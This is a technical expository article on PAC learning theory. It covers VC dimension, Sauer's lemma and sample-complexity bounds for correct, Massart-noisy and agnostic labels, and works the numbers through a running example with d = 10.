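# What a learner can guarantee when labels are corrupted or the test data shift: VC dimension and agnostic lower bounds

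## Stating the guarantee: errors, assumptions about labels, and VC dimension

Statistical learning theory studies how well a prediction rule chosen on a sample of examples will do on examples outside the sample. A typical result has the form "with n examples the error will be at most this much, except with a small probability". Leslie Valiant introduced the standard version in 1984 under the name probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For rules that answer yes or no, the number of examples needed depends mainly on a property of the set of rules the learner chooses from, called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who worked out the theory around 1970. The number of examples needed also depends heavily on the assumptions made about the labels and on whether future examples come from the same source as the sample.

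### Errors and the form of the promise

An example is a pair (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its label, 0 or 1. A distribution D determines how often each pair occurs. A learner is any procedure that takes a sample of n examples, drawn independently from D, and returns a prediction rule. The error of a rule g, written L(g), is the probability that g(x) differs from y on a fresh example from D. The training error is the fraction of the sample that g mislabels. The guarantee concerns L(g). The learner does not know D, so it can compute the training error but not L(g).

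The hypothesis class is the set of rules against which we compare the learner. The lowest error of any rule in the class is the best-in-class error, L\*, and the learner's error minus L\* is the excess error. A guarantee specifies the largest acceptable excess error, ε, and the failure probability, δ, which is the chance over the draw of the sample that the excess error is greater than ε. We cannot set δ to zero, because the n examples in an unlucky sample may all be identical. The sample complexity is the smallest n at which some learner keeps its excess error within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, on every distribution that the assumptions allow.

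Suppose, for example, that eight patients have readings 1 to 8 on a blood test, and their labels for some disease, in order of reading, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Let the class consist of all thresholds, the rules that predict 1 exactly when the reading is at least some number t. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Setting t = 3.5 mislabels only the patient with reading 5, and t = 5.5 mislabels only the patient with reading 4, so ERM can choose either rule, with a training error of 1/8. Setting t = 4.5 mislabels both patients.

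ERM is a proper learner because its output always belongs to the class. An improper learner may output any rule. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) analyse an improper learner that memorises its sample in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. It repeats the recorded label for every x in the sample and follows an ERM rule everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the eight patients, and its output is not a threshold. Whether it improves on ERM depends on how the labels arose.

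### Three assumptions about the labels

In the realisable setting, some rule in the class labels every example correctly, so L\* = 0 and excess error equals error. The eight patients' labels already rule out this assumption for thresholds, since no threshold gives 1 at reading 4 and 0 at reading 5. If the patient at 5 had been ill, a cut at 3.5 would have fitted the sample perfectly, but that would not have proved the assumption, because a ninth patient could still violate it. Whether the assumption holds depends on both the class and the distribution. A richer class, such as one that allows two separate ranges of readings, can fit all eight labels.

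Under Massart noise, the class contains a correct rule f, but the recorded labels are sometimes wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defines the label of x as f(x), flipped with probability η(x). This probability may vary from point to point but never exceeds a cap η below one half. The margin is h = 1 − 2η. Suppose every label flips with probability 0.2. If the true cut is 3.5, the label at reading 5 was flipped; if it is 5.5, the label at reading 4 was. The eight labels are equally likely under these two cuts, and a quarter as likely under a cut at 4.5, which requires two flips. More patients with readings 4 and 5 would show which cut is right, because the majority label at each reading tends to be correct, whereas memorising a single record would preserve its label even if it had been flipped.

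Under this noise, "error" can mean two things: disagreement with the recorded label, or disagreement with f. Where a rule g agrees with f, it mismatches the label with probability η(x). Where it disagrees, the probability is 1 − η(x), which is larger by 1 − 2η(x), and this difference is at least h. Averaging over x, Goldwasser and colleagues obtain

L(g) − L\* ≥ h · Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)],

where L\* is the average of η(x). With η = 0.2 the margin is 0.6, so an excess error of 0.01 leaves room for g to disagree with the true rule on at most one patient in sixty. As η approaches one half the margin vanishes, and the inequality no longer limits the disagreement at all.

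The agnostic setting makes no assumptions about the labels. Reading 4 may always go with the disease and reading 5 never, for a biological reason that no threshold captures, or both labels may be coin tosses. The learner only has to come close to the error of the best threshold. If the population consists of the eight readings in equal shares, with exactly the labels above, then L\* = 1/8, and a guarantee with ε = 0.01 permits an error of 0.135. Even with a small ε, the learned rule can be wrong much of the time if L\* is large.

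Other assumptions lie in between. Ben-David and colleagues study labels that follow a fixed function of x which need not belong to the class. For example, a detailed enough scan may determine the diagnosis, but by a rule too complicated for the model. These labels have no noise, so memorising a record is safe, but L\* can still be large.

### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those points agrees with some rule in the class. To shatter ten points, for example, the class must produce all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

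Proving that the VC dimension equals d therefore requires showing that some set of d points is shattered and that no set of d + 1 points is. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that finding one set of d + 1 points that is not shattered does not prove the second part. His example is the class of lines through the origin of the plane, each labelling one side 1 and the other 0. Two points on the same ray from the origin always receive the same label, but the VC dimension is still 2 because lines in the class can label other pairs of points in all four ways.

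Four classes recur in the theory, and both halves of the argument are short for each.

| Class | Sets it shatters | Pattern it cannot produce | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds: 1 from t upwards | any one point | 1, 0 on two points in increasing order | 1 |
| Intervals: 1 between a and b | any two points | 1, 0, 1 on three points in increasing order | 2 |
| Functions equal to 1 at exactly one integer | any one integer | 1, 1 on two integers | 1 |
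| Functions equal to 1 at exactly d integers | any d integers | all 1s on d + 1 integers | d |

A function in the last row's class must take the value 1 exactly d times, but it can still produce a pattern with fewer 1s. There are infinitely many integers, so it can place the remaining 1s outside the set in question. Goldwasser and colleagues use both integer classes to prove lower bounds. The classes are convenient for this because they have almost no structure that would let a learner infer one label from another.

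VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Linear rules on k measurements, with a free offset, have k + 1 parameters and VC dimension k + 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard counterexample, a class built from a sine wave whose frequency is the only parameter. Raising the frequency makes it possible to match any labels on any number of suitably chosen points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

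The running example is a class with d = 10, a target excess error of ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05. Linear rules on nine measurements form such a class, as do functions equal to 1 at exactly ten integers. The target is an error of at most 1% if the best rule in the class is perfect, and at most 9% if the best rule errs on 8% of cases. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) collects the standard upper bounds in an appendix. In these bounds, the sample size grows as d/ε in the realisable setting and as d/ε² in the agnostic one. For the running example, this gives 1,000 and 100,000 respectively, before constants and the contribution of δ.

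### Sauer's lemma, and why an infinite class is manageable

For one rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, the training error is very likely to be close to the true error. The training error is less reliable when the learner uses the same sample to choose among many rules. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by a single trial shot, where one of enough poor archers will hit the bullseye by luck. For a finite class of M rules, adding up each rule's probability of having a misleadingly low training error shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule's error exceeds its training error by more than √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. For thresholds, however, M is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

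The remedy is to count labelling patterns instead of rules. There are infinitely many thresholds between readings 3 and 4, but all of them label the eight patients identically. A choice among them owes nothing to the sample and so cannot overfit it. On eight distinct readings the thresholds produce just nine patterns. The growth function m(n) is the largest number of patterns that a class produces on any n points. Up to n = d it equals 2ⁿ, by the definition of VC dimension. Sauer's lemma limits what happens afterwards:

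m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ nᵈ + 1,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The lemma also goes by the name Sauer–Shelah–Perles, and according to *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026), Vapnik and Chervonenkis had earlier proved a slightly weaker form.

The proof is an induction on the number of points. Let B(n,d) be the largest possible number of patterns on n points when no d + 1 of the points are shattered. Set the last point aside and look at the patterns on the other n − 1. There are at most B(n−1,d) of them. Some extend to the last point with both labels and so count twice in the full list. These doubled patterns cannot shatter any d of the n − 1 points, because together with the last point that would make a shattered set of size d + 1. There are therefore at most B(n−1,d−1) of them, and

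B(n,d) ≤ B(n−1,d) + B(n−1,d−1).

Binomial coefficients satisfy the same recursion, which gives the sum in the lemma. No smaller bound holds for every class of dimension d, because the functions equal to 1 at exactly d integers produce every pattern with at most d ones, and the number of such patterns equals that sum.

In the running example, 1,000 points have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible label patterns. A class with d = 10 produces at most about 2.7 × 10²³ of them. The guarantee depends on the natural logarithm of the number of patterns, which is at most about 54 for this class, compared with 693 for all possible patterns.

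The true error still depends on the whole distribution, not just the sample points, so the proof introduces an imaginary second sample of the same size. A rule that does much worse on the distribution than on the real sample will probably also do much worse on the imaginary sample than on the real one. This comparison involves only 2n points, on which the class has at most m(2n) patterns. For each pattern, the chance that the mistakes fall so unevenly between the two halves shrinks exponentially with n, while by Sauer's lemma the number of patterns grows only as a power of n. If the VC dimension is infinite, there can be 2²ⁿ patterns, and the argument fails.

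### What upper and lower bounds mean

An upper bound on sample complexity means that some learner, given n examples, meets the target on every allowed distribution. A lower bound means that for every learner there is an allowed distribution on which, given n examples, it misses the target. This distribution may depend on the learner. No single distribution makes every learner miss the target, because for any distribution there is a learner that ignores the data and outputs the best rule for that distribution.

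Suppose the learner gets five correctly labelled examples, drawn from ten points that the running example's class shatters, each with probability 1/10. At least five points remain unseen. Some rule in the class produces each of the 1,024 possible labellings of the ten points. On an unseen point, any prediction is wrong for half of the labellings that fit the sample, so the expected error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 5 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an expected error of at least 1/4. Since an error never exceeds 1, the learner's error on that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, well above the permitted δ of 0.05. Which labelling is bad depends on the learner. For example, a learner that predicts 0 on every unseen point gets at least half the points wrong when all the labels are 1, but none wrong when they are all 0.

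The lower bound for the class concerns the worst distribution for each learner, so a particular data set can still be easy. Suppose the labels are correct and one point has 99.5% of the probability. A learner that sees this point once and predicts its label there has an error of at most 0.005, whatever it predicts elsewhere. One training example is therefore enough to meet the target in the running example with probability 0.995.

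The strength of a lower bound also depends on what is fixed before the learner is chosen. For test data from a different distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues show that for each VC dimension there is a concept class, with fixed training and test distributions, for which every learner does badly under some choice of the correct rule. Knowing both distributions would therefore not help the learner, but the result covers at least one class of each VC dimension, not necessarily every class. The basic lower bound for correct labels, of order d/ε, is stronger in this respect because it holds for every nontrivial class.

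The three label assumptions are nested, since correct labels are Massart noise with η = 0 and the agnostic setting places no restriction on the labels. An agnostic upper bound therefore still holds when the labels are correct, though it may require far more examples than necessary. Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, so if a sample is too small when every label is correct, it is also too small when labels may be noisy or arbitrary.

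## How many examples are needed when every label is correct

When some rule in the class labels every example correctly, the sample complexity is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. For the running example (d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), this is about 1,300, though the true number may differ by a constant factor. Researchers had proved the lower bound by 1989, but they found a learner that attains it for every class only in 2015, because the obvious candidate, ERM, can need about ln(1/ε) times as many examples.

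In this setting ERM always finds a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. Such a rule is called consistent.

### The double-sample argument

A single rule with error above ε labels all n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). At ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004. One mistake is enough to eliminate a bad rule, so the learner doesn't have to estimate the rule's error precisely, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

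For an infinite class, the argument with Sauer's lemma and an imaginary second sample takes three steps when the labels are correct.

1. Let A be the event that some consistent rule has error above ε. On a second sample of n examples, that rule makes more than εn mistakes on average. If εn is at least 8, it makes at least εn/2 mistakes with probability at least 1/2. So Pr[A] ≤ 2·Pr[B], where B is the event that some rule makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second.
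2. Pool the 2n examples and split them at random into two halves. This leaves the probability of B unchanged, since all the examples are independent draws from one distribution. For a fixed pattern with k mistakes on the pool, the chance that all k land in the second half is at most 2⁻ᵏ.
3. The class produces at most m(2n) patterns on the pool, so Pr[A] ≤ 2·m(2n)·2^(−εn/2).

Sauer's lemma gives m(2n) ≤ (2en/d)ᵈ. The failure probability is therefore at most δ once

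n ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (d ln(2en/d) + ln(2/δ)).

The extra factor comes from ln(2en/d). Any n that satisfies the inequality is larger than d/ε, so this logarithm is larger than ln(1/ε). In the running example, the inequality holds from roughly n = 29,000, where the logarithm is about 9.7. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses a classical 1989 version by Blumer and colleagues, in which the failure probability is at most 2(13/ε)^(2d)·e^(−εn/4). That version makes the dependence on ε explicit but requires about 59,000 examples.

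For some ERM learners, the factor of ln(1/ε) in the number of examples is necessary. Suppose the class consists of the functions equal to 1 at exactly ten integers, examples are drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to 999, and the true rule has its ten 1s above 999, so that every label is 0. As long as at least ten of the 999 integers are missing from the sample, an ERM learner can put its own ten 1s on missing integers. Its rule then fits every example but has error 10/999, just over the target ε = 0.01. After n examples, the expected number of missing integers is about 999·e^(−n/999), which falls to ten near n = 4,600, or (d/ε)·ln(1/ε). Getting below ten with probability 0.95 takes about 5,200 examples. Another ERM learner might put its 1s above 999 and make no errors, but a guarantee for every ERM learner must also hold for the one that puts them on missing integers.

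### Rare points: what no learner can avoid

The lower bound uses ten points that the class shatters. One has probability 0.946 and the other nine have probability 0.006 each, so the rare points have a total probability of 0.054. A fair coin flip decides the label of each rare point. Whatever the flips give, some rule in the class fits all the labels, but a learner can only guess the labels of the rare points it has not seen.

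With 165 examples, a given rare point is unseen with probability 0.994¹⁶⁵ ≈ 0.370, and a guess there is wrong half the time. The expected error is therefore at least

9 × 0.006 × 0.370 × ½ ≈ 0.0100.

For at least one fixed labelling, the learner's expected error is at least as high as this average over the coin tosses. The rare points have a total probability of 0.054, which is approximately 2eε, the best choice for this argument. If the total were smaller, mistakes on those points would add too little to the expected error, and if it were larger, the learner would see the points too soon. For general d and ε, the construction keeps the expected error at ε or above until n is about (d − 1)/(2eε).

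The guarantee allows the error to exceed 0.01 in 5% of samples, so an expected error of 0.01 does not by itself violate it. In this construction, the error exceeds 0.01 when the learner mislabels two or more rare points. The probability of this is about 0.52 with 165 examples and about 0.06 with 400, which is still above the allowed 5%. So 400 examples are too few for any learner in the running example.

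A single rare point, with probability just above ε, is enough to produce the term ln(1/δ)/ε. A sample of n examples misses that point with probability close to (1 − ε)ⁿ. When it does, a deterministic learner's prediction there is wrong for one of the two possible labels, which puts its error above ε. With ε = 0.01, bringing the failure probability down to 0.05 takes 299 examples.

The published constants are more conservative. Hanneke (2015), *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, quotes two standard lower bounds: (d − 1)/(32ε), which holds for δ up to 0.01, and ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first gives about 28 examples. For the same ε and δ = 0.05, the second gives about 297.

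### The one-inclusion graph

In the late 1980s, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found the first way to avoid the logarithmic factor. Their learner takes the sample and one test point together and predicts only that point's label.

On three points, the rules that assign 1 to at most one point produce the patterns 000, 100, 010 and 001. The one-inclusion graph joins two patterns by an edge when they differ at exactly one point, so it joins 000 to each of the other three. If the learner has seen that the first two labels are both 0 and must predict the third, 000 and 001 both fit, and an edge joins them. The learner has given every edge a direction in advance, and it predicts the third label of the pattern this edge points to. If the first two labels had been 1 and 0, only 100 would fit, so the learner would predict 0.

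If we hide each of the three labels in turn, the learner errs at a hidden point exactly when the edge for that point leads away from the true pattern, so the number of mistakes equals the number of edges leaving that pattern. If all three edges point towards 000, the learner makes no mistakes when 000 is the true pattern and one mistake when any of the others is. If all three point away from 000, the learner gets every hidden label wrong when 000 is the true pattern.

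For a class of VC dimension d, we can direct the edges so that at most d go out of any pattern, because every set of patterns contains at most d edges per pattern. The n training examples and the test example are drawn independently, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the test example. The expected error is therefore at most d/(n + 1), with no logarithmic factor. In the running example, 999 training examples guarantee an expected error of at most 1%.

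A small expected error is a weaker guarantee than a small error in 95% of samples. Markov's inequality converts the first into the second but increases the number of examples needed by a factor of 1/δ, which here means 19,999 examples. Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm needs far fewer. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted the conjecture for a wide range of classes, including intervals and linear rules in the plane. In their simplest construction, the examples are uniform on 2n points and the true labels are all 0. They direct the edges so that, for about one sample in 2n, the learner predicts 1 at every unseen point and so errs on half the distribution. They use an error-correcting code to choose these bad samples so that no two require conflicting directions, and the number of edges leaving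 the all-zero pattern stays small. The average error is still small because the mistakes are concentrated in a few samples.

A majority vote fixes this problem. In *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) run the algorithm on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1 and take the majority prediction. They leave out smaller values of t because a rule trained on t examples errs on the next one with probability about d/t, and these probabilities sum to about d·ln n over the whole sample but only about d·ln 4 over the last three quarters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has error at most 9.64·(d + ln(2/δ))/n. For every class with d = 10, about 13,200 examples are therefore enough for error at most 1% with probability at least 95%. The method also works for partial classes, whose rules may be undefined at some points. In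 *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, Zou (2026) describes a sample size of the same order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, as settled for both kinds of class.

### From Hanneke's learner to a majority of three

The other route keeps ERM and combines several consistent rules. It rests on an observation by Hans Simon about when two rules err together. Let h be a rule with error r, and train a consistent rule g on N fresh examples. About rN of these fall where h is wrong, and g labels all of them correctly. Applying the ERM bound inside that region shows that g errs on a fraction of it of order (d/(rN))·ln(rN/d). Multiplying by r gives the probability that both rules are wrong, which is of order

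(d/N) · ln(rN/d).

If h is an ordinary ERM rule, then r is about (d/N)·ln(N/d), and the logarithm becomes the logarithm of a logarithm. If r is a constant times d/N, the logarithm is a constant.

Hanneke's learner, published in 2016, uses recursion to ensure the second case. It splits the data into a working part and three further parts, then calls itself three times on the working part, each time adding a different pair of the further parts to the training data. Each call therefore leaves out one part that the other two calls train on. By induction, the vote within each call has error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, so a rule from another call seldom errs in the same places, and the overall vote attains the optimal order.

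The recursion trains about n^0.79 rules, or 6,561 for 65,536 examples. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that bagging, a standard practical method, does as well. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, draws random samples with replacement from the training data, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote. The guarantee requires 18·ln(2n/δ) such samples, or 267 for the same data at δ = 0.05.

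Three rules are enough. The method splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs the same ERM learner on each, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong at x only if at least two rules are. If a rule trained on a random block errs at x with probability p(x), two independently trained rules both err there with probability p(x)². In the example with 999 integers, an integer missing from one block is often present in another, so the misplaced 1s tend to be outvoted. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that the expected error of this vote is of order d/n, while a single ERM rule can be worse by a factor of ln(n/d). They also showed that the blocks need to be separate. Simon's earlier scheme, in which each rule trains on all the data of the one before plus a new block, cannot in general remove the last double logarithm. Their bound for a given failure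 probability δ still contained a double logarithm, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in June 2026 with an error bound of 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

### When the output must belong to the class

All of these optimal learners are improper, since a majority vote of rules in the class need not belong to the class. A small example shows why a proper learner may need more examples. Suppose there are 100 points, and each rule in the class assigns 1 to exactly one of them. The true rule assigns 1 to a point that never occurs, and the other 99 points are equally likely. A proper learner must also assign 1 to some point, and any wrong choice gives an error of 1/99, which is above 0.01. It can identify the right point only by seeing all the others, which takes 513 examples on average. If the true point is chosen at random, every proper learner still fails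 in about one sample in ten after 600 examples. An improper learner can predict 0 everywhere except where it has seen a 1. With 299 examples, it meets the target for this class on every distribution.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, turned this into a general criterion based on hollow stars. A hollow star is a finite set of labelled points that no rule in the class fits, but changing any single label gives a set that some rule does fit. The 100 points, all labelled 0, form a hollow star. If a class has hollow stars of unlimited size, then for arbitrarily small ε every proper learner needs at least of order (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples. For each d, there is a class of VC dimension d for which proper learners need the full (d/ε)·ln(1/ε). If the hollow stars are bounded in size, then under mild conditions on the class a suitable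 proper learner avoids the factor ln(1/ε), though the number of examples it needs also depends on the bound.

Linear rules are in the favourable group, since their hollow stars have at most d + 1 points. The support vector machine (SVM), which chooses the separating boundary farthest from the nearest examples, is a proper learner and also an ERM learner. On k measurements, at most k + 1 examples determine its boundary, and removing any other example leaves it unchanged. From this stability Bousquet and colleagues derive an error below

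(2/(n − 2s)) · (s ln 4 + ln(1/δ)), where s = k + 1.

For linear rules on nine measurements, s = 10, and 3,392 examples are enough to meet the target. Other ERM learners for linear rules can still need more examples by a logarithmic factor.

| Learner | Classes covered | Examples proved sufficient in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | linear rules on nine measurements | 3,392 |
| Majority of one-inclusion rules on prefixes | every class with d = 10 | about 13,200 |
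| Any ERM learner | every class with d = 10 | about 29,000 |
| Majority of three, by its optimal bound | every class with d = 10 | about 13 billion |

The last figure reflects the constant in the proof, not how well the method performs. Applying the double-sample bound to each of the three blocks separately lowers it to about 138,000. Anyone who needs a number today should take it from one of the first three rows, even though the majority of three has the better asymptotic order.

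### Data with label errors

The usual mistake is to use these sample sizes for data in which some labels are wrong. It shows during training, when no rule in the class fits the sample. ERM still returns a rule, with mistakes on perhaps 3% of the sample, and it is easy to quote the 1% guarantee as if nothing had happened. (An SVM in the strict form above has no solution at all on such data.)

The proof fails at its second step if a rule may make mistakes on the first half of the pooled examples. If a rule makes 80 mistakes in total, the chance that all 80 fall in the second half is at most 2⁻⁸⁰. But the proof must now also cover splits such as 30 mistakes in the first half and 50 in the second, and the chance of a split at least that uneven in the same direction is about one in sixty. The learner then has to estimate error rates instead of eliminating every rule that errs.

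The number of extra examples needed depends on the best-in-class error, L\*. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) gives a lower bound on the excess error of order √(L\*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n. When L\* is well below ε, the second term dominates and the number of examples needed is of the same order as in the realisable case. When L\* is larger than ε, that number grows by a factor of about L\*/ε. With L\* = 0.08 and ε = 0.01, the 1,300 examples become about 10,400, ignoring constant factors.

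Removing label noise does not always reduce the number of examples needed. For every d, there is a class of VC dimension d that can still require on the order of d/ε² examples when the labels follow a fixed rule outside the class, according to a 2014 result that Ben-David and colleagues cite.

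## How many examples are needed when label noise is bounded

Under Massart noise, the labels of a correct rule f are flipped at random with probability at most η. A learner then needs on the order of d/(hε) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where h = 1 − 2η is the margin. In the running example (d = 10, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), setting η = 0.4 gives h = 0.2 and 5,000 examples before constants, compared with 1,000 for correct labels and 100,000 for arbitrary ones. The best-in-class error L\* can be as high as 0.4 here, and the formula at the end of the previous section, which uses no other information about the noise, would then give about 52,000. The Massart estimate is lower because it also uses the fact that, at every point, the label agrees with f with probability at least 0.6.

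### Clean error and noisy error

We can picture the noise as coming from an adversary who knows f and, before the learner draws any data, sets a flip probability η(x) from 0 to η for every x. Each label then flips at random with probability η(x), so the adversary cannot choose which individual labels are wrong. If η(x) is the same everywhere, the model reduces to random classification noise.

Call L(g) the noisy error of a rule g, and Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] its clean error. Recall that wherever g disagrees with f, its chance of mismatching the recorded label is higher than f's by 1 − 2η(x). This difference always lies between h and 1, so averaging over x limits the excess error from both sides:

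h · Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ L(g) − L\* ≤ Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)].

With h = 0.2, an excess error of 0.01 is compatible with any clean error from 0.01 to 0.05. If every label flips with probability 0.4, the clean error is exactly 0.05 and the noisy error is 0.41, so a rule that is right about 95% of patients appears to fail on 41% of the test records. Anyone who wants a clean error of at most 1% has to aim for an excess error of 0.002, which takes five times as many examples. (One method for shifted test data begins by cleaning noisy labels to this kind of standard.)

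Rules can also rank differently under the two errors. Suppose g₁ disagrees with f on 3% of patients, whose labels never flip, and g₂ disagrees on 10% of patients, whose labels flip with probability 0.4. The excess errors are 0.03 and 0.02, so g₂ has the lower error on noisy labels, although its clean error is more than three times as large. This cannot happen when the flip probability is constant, because the excess error is then h times the clean error.

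### From the inequality to a sample size

ERM prefers a bad rule g to f only if g makes no more mistakes than f on the sample. Examples on which the two rules agree have no influence on this comparison. On each of the others exactly one rule is mistaken, and it is g with probability at least 1 − η. If g has excess error ε and all the noise is at the cap, the rules disagree on a fraction ε/h of examples. A standard exponential (Chernoff) bound then gives

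Pr[g makes no more mistakes than f] ≤ (1 − (ε/h)(1 − √(1 − h²)))ⁿ ≤ e^(−nhε/2).

The same bound holds if the flip probabilities vary below the cap. With h = 1 the middle expression becomes (1 − ε)ⁿ, the bound for correct labels. The exponent contains h rather than h² because two effects partly cancel. Telling a coin of bias 0.6 from one of bias 0.4 (h = 0.2) takes on the order of 1/h² tosses. But a rule with excess error ε disagrees with f more often when the noise is heavier, so n examples provide nε/h relevant tosses.

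For a finite class of M rules, adding up the failure probabilities shows that ERM meets the target once n ≥ (2/(hε)) · ln(M/δ). For the class of all 1,024 labellings of ten points, which has d = 10, about 9,900 examples are enough, compared with about 1,000 when the labels are correct.

Infinite classes need a finer argument. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, proved that the expected excess error of ERM is at most a constant times

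- (d/(nh)) · (1 + ln(nh²/d)) if h > √(d/n),
- √(d/n) if h ≤ √(d/n).

The two expressions are equal when h = √(d/n). For d = 10 and h = 0.2, they are equal at n = 250, and with fewer examples the noise cap does not improve the order of the guarantee. For a target ε, the cap helps only when ε is well below h. For example, at η = 0.495, h equals the target of 0.01, and d/(hε) is 100,000, the same as in the agnostic setting.

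*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) gives a version for a stated failure probability, in which ERM needs a constant times (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/(hε) examples. For the running example, this is about 24,500 times the constant. Because the constant has no stated value, the figure shows how the requirement scales but can't be used as a guarantee.

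### Biased coins on a shattered set

The lower bound again uses ten shattered points. Nine of them share a total probability of 0.43, and the tenth has the rest. A fair coin decides the true label of each of the nine, and each label recorded there is wrong with probability 0.4. Without noise, seeing a point once would be enough to learn its label, but here the learner can do no better than follow the majority of the labels recorded at each point.

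After 750 examples each of the nine points has about 36 labels, and the majority is wrong with probability about 0.115. A wrong prediction costs only 0.2 of the point's probability in noisy error, so the expected excess error is

0.43 × 0.2 × 0.115 ≈ 0.0099.

It passes 0.01 at about 745 examples. The total of 0.43 is the best choice for this construction. When h is small and ε is well below h, the same calculation shows that the expected excess error stays at or above ε until n reaches about (d − 1)/(6hε).

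Massart and Nédélec use the same set and give each of the d − 1 points probability 2/(9nh²), so each receives only about 2/(9h²) labels. They obtain a lower bound of (d − 1)/(54nh), which in the running example shows only that 83 examples are too few. If h is far below √(d/n), these probabilities would add up to more than 1. The adversary then uses less noise than the cap allows, with a margin of about √(d/n), which gives the slower rate. The proof depends on a limit on how well any learner can tell which way a coin is biased. The agnostic lower bound depends on the same limit, and the full proof of it belongs there.

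An expected excess error of 0.01 does not contradict a guarantee that may fail in 5% of samples. We can get a contradiction by giving each of the nine points a probability just above 0.05, so that a wrong prediction at any one of them adds more than 0.01 to the excess error. After 3,000 examples, each point has about 150 labels, and the majority label at any one point is wrong with probability about 0.007. At least one of the nine majority labels is therefore wrong in about 6% of samples, which is more than the 5% allowed. So 3,000 examples are too few for any learner, and the number required for the class of all labellings of ten points lies between 3,000 and 9,900.

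### When the logarithm is necessary

On that ten-point class, ERM is a majority vote at each point. With random tie-breaking, its expected excess error falls to 0.01 by about 830 examples, for any point probabilities and any flip rates the adversary chooses below the cap. The lower bound was 745, so the two bounds are too close to differ by a logarithmic factor. Massart and Nédélec show that the upper and lower bounds also match, up to a constant, for the class of all subsets of any finite set.

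The functions equal to 1 at exactly ten integers also have VC dimension 10, but they are harder to learn from noisy labels. Suppose ten of 120 equally likely integers have true label 1. After 4,000 examples, each integer has about 33 labels. Of the 110 integers with true label 0, about two will by chance have so many recorded 1s that the learner's best guess is 1, and about four of the ten true 1s will have too few recorded 1s to be identified. These six wrong predictions raise the error rate by 6 × 0.2/120 = 0.01. By this rough calculation, the class needs about five times as many examples as the ten points do, because the learner has to find the 1s among many candidates, and each extra candidate is another 0 that noise could make look like a 1.

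Massart and Nédélec turned this into a theorem. Suppose that, for every N from 4D upwards, the class can pick out every subset of size D from some N points. Then, for h ≥ √(D/n), the expected excess error of any learner is, on some allowed distribution, at least a constant times

(1 − h) · (D/(nh)) · (1 + ln(nh²/D)).

The theorem covers the integer class, with D = d. It also covers linear rules on k ≥ 2 measurements, with D equal to k/2 rounded down, so the logarithm appears even for ordinary linear classifiers. Majority votes of ERM rules remove it when labels are correct, but no learner can remove it at a fixed noise rate. The bound needs some factor like 1 − h because the logarithm disappears at h = 1.

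VC dimension alone therefore does not determine the sample size under bounded noise. A second quantity, the star number s, explains part of the difference. It is the largest number of points for which the class contains a rule f₀ and, for each point, another rule that disagrees with f₀ at that point and agrees with it at all the others. Thresholds have star number 2, since only the nearest point on either side of the cut can change its label alone. The class of all subsets of ten points has star number 10. Intervals and linear rules in the plane have infinite star number.

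Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), in *Localization of VC Classes*, give the resulting bound for ERM, of order

(d/(nh)) · ln(min(nh²/d, s)) + ln(1/δ)/(nh).

For thresholds, the logarithm stops growing almost immediately. For the ten-point class, the bound still contains ln 10, which the majority-vote calculation shows is unnecessary. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke conclude that d and s together are still not the right measure. They instead count the clearly different patterns the class produces close to a given rule, at the distance where the logarithm of that count balances the sample size. This count gives an upper bound for ERM in every class and, under regularity conditions, a matching lower bound.

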